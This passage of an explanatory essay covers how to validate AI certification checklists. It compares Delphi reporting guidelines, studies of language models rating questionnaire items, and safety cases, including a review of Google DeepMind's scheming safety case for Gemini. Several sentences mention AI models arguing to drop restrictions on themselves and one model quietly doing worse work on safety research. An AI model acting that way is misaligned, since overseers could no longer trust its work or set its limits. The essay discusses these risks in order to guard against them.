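| A pilot or pretest of the questionnaire | Yes | No, 42% |
| When the study took place | Yes | No, 67% |
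| Perspectives missing from the panel | No separate item | Yes |
| The rule for ending the rounds | No separate item | Yes |

An AI checklist organiser who follows DELPHISTAR alone could fail to report that half the panel worked for the companies seeking certification, so organisers would do best to follow both guidelines. The contrast between the guidelines is also a small example of how far two panels can differ on nearly the same question, even when many of their members know the Delphi method well.

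Good reporting lets readers see how a checklist's items were chosen and why, even if they disagree with the choices. During ACCORD's development, support for an item on the role of patients and the public fell from 87.5% to 73.1% and ended at 76.0%, below the 80% threshold. The steering committee voted 11 to 0 to restore the item because patients are essential in some kinds of study.

However, neither guideline sets a standard for the quality of the panel. Gattrell and colleagues state that ACCORD "is not a methodological guideline", and Niederberger and colleagues acknowledge that there are no established criteria for judging a Delphi study's quality. An organiser could recruit ten friends, set the threshold at 51% and still comply with both guidelines by reporting it all. ACCORD was also not intended for fields outside health, although *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation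 and elaboration* suggests that it may be useful in related ones, such as the social and educational sciences. Medical journals can insist on a guideline before they publish a study, but a certifier can publish a checklist on its own website, so buyers and regulators would have to demand the report.

### Language models on the panel

Organisers could save a lot of time if language models could do the rating. Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, tried this on two new questionnaires about trust between doctors and the families of children in emergency and surgical care. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 to rate the items as particular people, such as a surgeon or a parent, and compared the ratings with those of three to seven human experts. In 89% to 100% of cases, the human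 and simulated panels agreed on whether an item was relevant. The first round took the humans two weeks and the models two hours.

Both panels approved of nearly everything, which makes this agreement less impressive. In the second round, the simulated experts rated every question relevant in three of the four sets, so a program that always answered "relevant" would have matched the humans equally often on those sets. Boone and colleagues had also chosen only Claude for that round because its earlier ratings were closest to the humans'. The humans were better at spotting an unnecessary question. Four of the seven wanted to remove a question about honesty because another already covered it, although its item-level index was above 0.90 in both rounds.

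The simulated experts were not independent either. In the first round, 15 of them came from only three models, and Boone and colleagues acknowledge that a new persona changes the point of view but not the underlying model. An earlier summary of the project, listed by Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, pooled humans and models and reported high agreement (kappas of 0.83 to 0.88). The published paper reports the humans separately, and their kappas range from 0.20 to 1.00. If the organisers of an AI checklist pooled human and model ratings, agreement among similar models could hide disagreement among the humans.

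Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, gave a model a more limited role. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised the evidence and answered the questions, while small panels of senior experts supplied the judgement. In a test on treating insomnia, Gemini agreed with the majority of six specialists on 19 of 20 items. On the remaining item, it endorsed a newer class of sleeping pills without reservation, while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. The specialists often argued from experience or practicality, which Gemini never did.

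Speed and Metwally also asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six earlier expert groups, using only evidence from before each group's work. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions in their results section, but 84% of 32 in their discussion. Either figure may be too high, because telling a model to ignore later papers doesn't remove what it learned from them in training. One facilitator judged whether the answers matched, and both researchers worked for Google, which paid for the study.

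Even a perfect result in these studies would not settle whether models should help to write the standards for certifying models. If Gemini rates an item that Google will have to meet, Google's own product is helping to set the standard for Google. The model could favour its developer's habits simply because it learned from documents that describe them. It is also likely to miss what nobody has written about yet, which is where experts on advanced models most need help. More worryingly, a model might argue plausibly for dropping an item that would restrict models like itself, and a busy organiser might agree. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models quietly did worse work on some safety research.

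These risks are much smaller if models only make suggestions. They can propose hazards, search incident reports and point out ambiguous wording, and a person can check each suggestion before the panels see it. Organisers should use models from several developers and publish each model's suggestions. They could also delete a few important items from a draft and test whether the models identify what is missing. The models should not vote or be included in the number of experts stated on the certificate.

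### Arguing for one system at a time

Some researchers would rely much less on checklists and prefer a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that one system is safe enough in one setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer typically prepares the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

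The main attraction of a safety case is that the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, a step that a checklist leaves to its readers. Developers can also write a safety case for a new kind of system without waiting for a committee to revise a standard. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that a developer might make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. If a model becomes too capable for the first argument, its developer has to make a different one, whereas a developer using a checklist might keep completing the same items.

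Critics worry that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will notice mainly the evidence that it is. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for it about two years earlier. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* notes that the official report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety". *DesCert* (2022), a study of how to design systems for certification, reports the finding that a properly made safety case would have prevented the loss. Both can be true, but the second is little help to a regulator who can't easily tell a properly made case from one that is merely long.

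Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". Drilling at sea is dangerous under any rules, so comparing industries can't isolate the effect of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible objection, and add that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work well enough to justify the cost.

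Engineers can reduce the bias by analysing the hazards first, because people doing that work are looking for danger, as *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) points out. They can also document a search for reasons each step of the argument might fail, and write a counter-case that argues for the opposite conclusion, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends.

Barrett and colleagues used these methods to review a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked them. The reviewers replied that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security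 firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' own definition, which starts at losses of $1 billion, but it is enough to show that a single change can get past ordinary controls and cause severe harm.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but could not tell whether the company had relied on it for any decision.

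Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that developers mostly write AI safety cases after building the model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it got through tests without crashing.

A safety case, like a checklist, can miss a hazard even if its argument is flawless on every hazard it covers. Barrett and colleagues noticed such a gap in Google DeepMind's framework, which has categories for misuse and for misalignment but none for a combination of the two. Reviewers can compare a safety case with a well-validated checklist to find hazards the argument leaves out. The checklist's items can also supply evidence for routine claims. For example, the four requirements on network break-ins would support the claim that a developer would know if its model could break into networks. The developer would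 then have to argue, for this model and its users, why the ability or its absence makes severe harm unlikely. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, but that objection doesn't apply if the checklist supports the argument without replacing it.

The choice also depends on how many systems need assessing. The review of the Gemini case took six people about four person-months in total. That much work is practical for a few companies with models that could cause a disaster, but not for thousands of vendors of customer-service agents. Buyers of these agents also want to compare products, which is easier when every vendor has answered the same questions.

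### Models that change faster than the list

Developers can object that ten person-months of validation is impractical when they release a new model every few months. The elapsed time is a bigger problem than the labour. ACCORD's three rounds of voting alone took from October 2022 to February 2023, and almost three years passed between the founders' first request for an endorsement and publication. Barrett and colleagues expect developers under commercial pressure to want quick reviews, but leave open whether quicker ones are possible.

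Organisers validate the list rather than each model, so some of the validation can carry over from one model to the next. An item on isolating test environments, for example, will probably apply to the next five models unchanged. Organisers could keep such items in a stable core and put items that depend on models' current abilities in a separate module, with a standing panel that can vote within weeks. Only new or changed items would need to be validated again.

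Smaller panels might also save time. Speed and Metwally used six senior experts and a single round in which everyone had to explain their ratings, and found that the sixth expert added no new kind of reasoning. But they had defined the seven kinds of reasoning in advance, so the result doesn't rule out that a seventh expert would have named a new hazard. Language models can shorten drafting and the search for evidence, but recruitment and interviews with auditors would still take weeks.

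None of this fully answers the objection for the most advanced models, because their newest abilities are often the most dangerous and the checklist items covering those abilities have been tested the least. A developer could delay the release until the items are ready, which would be reasonable if the possible harm is severe. If the developer won't wait, the certifier can mark the new items as provisional, give them an expiry date and certify only that the developer met them.
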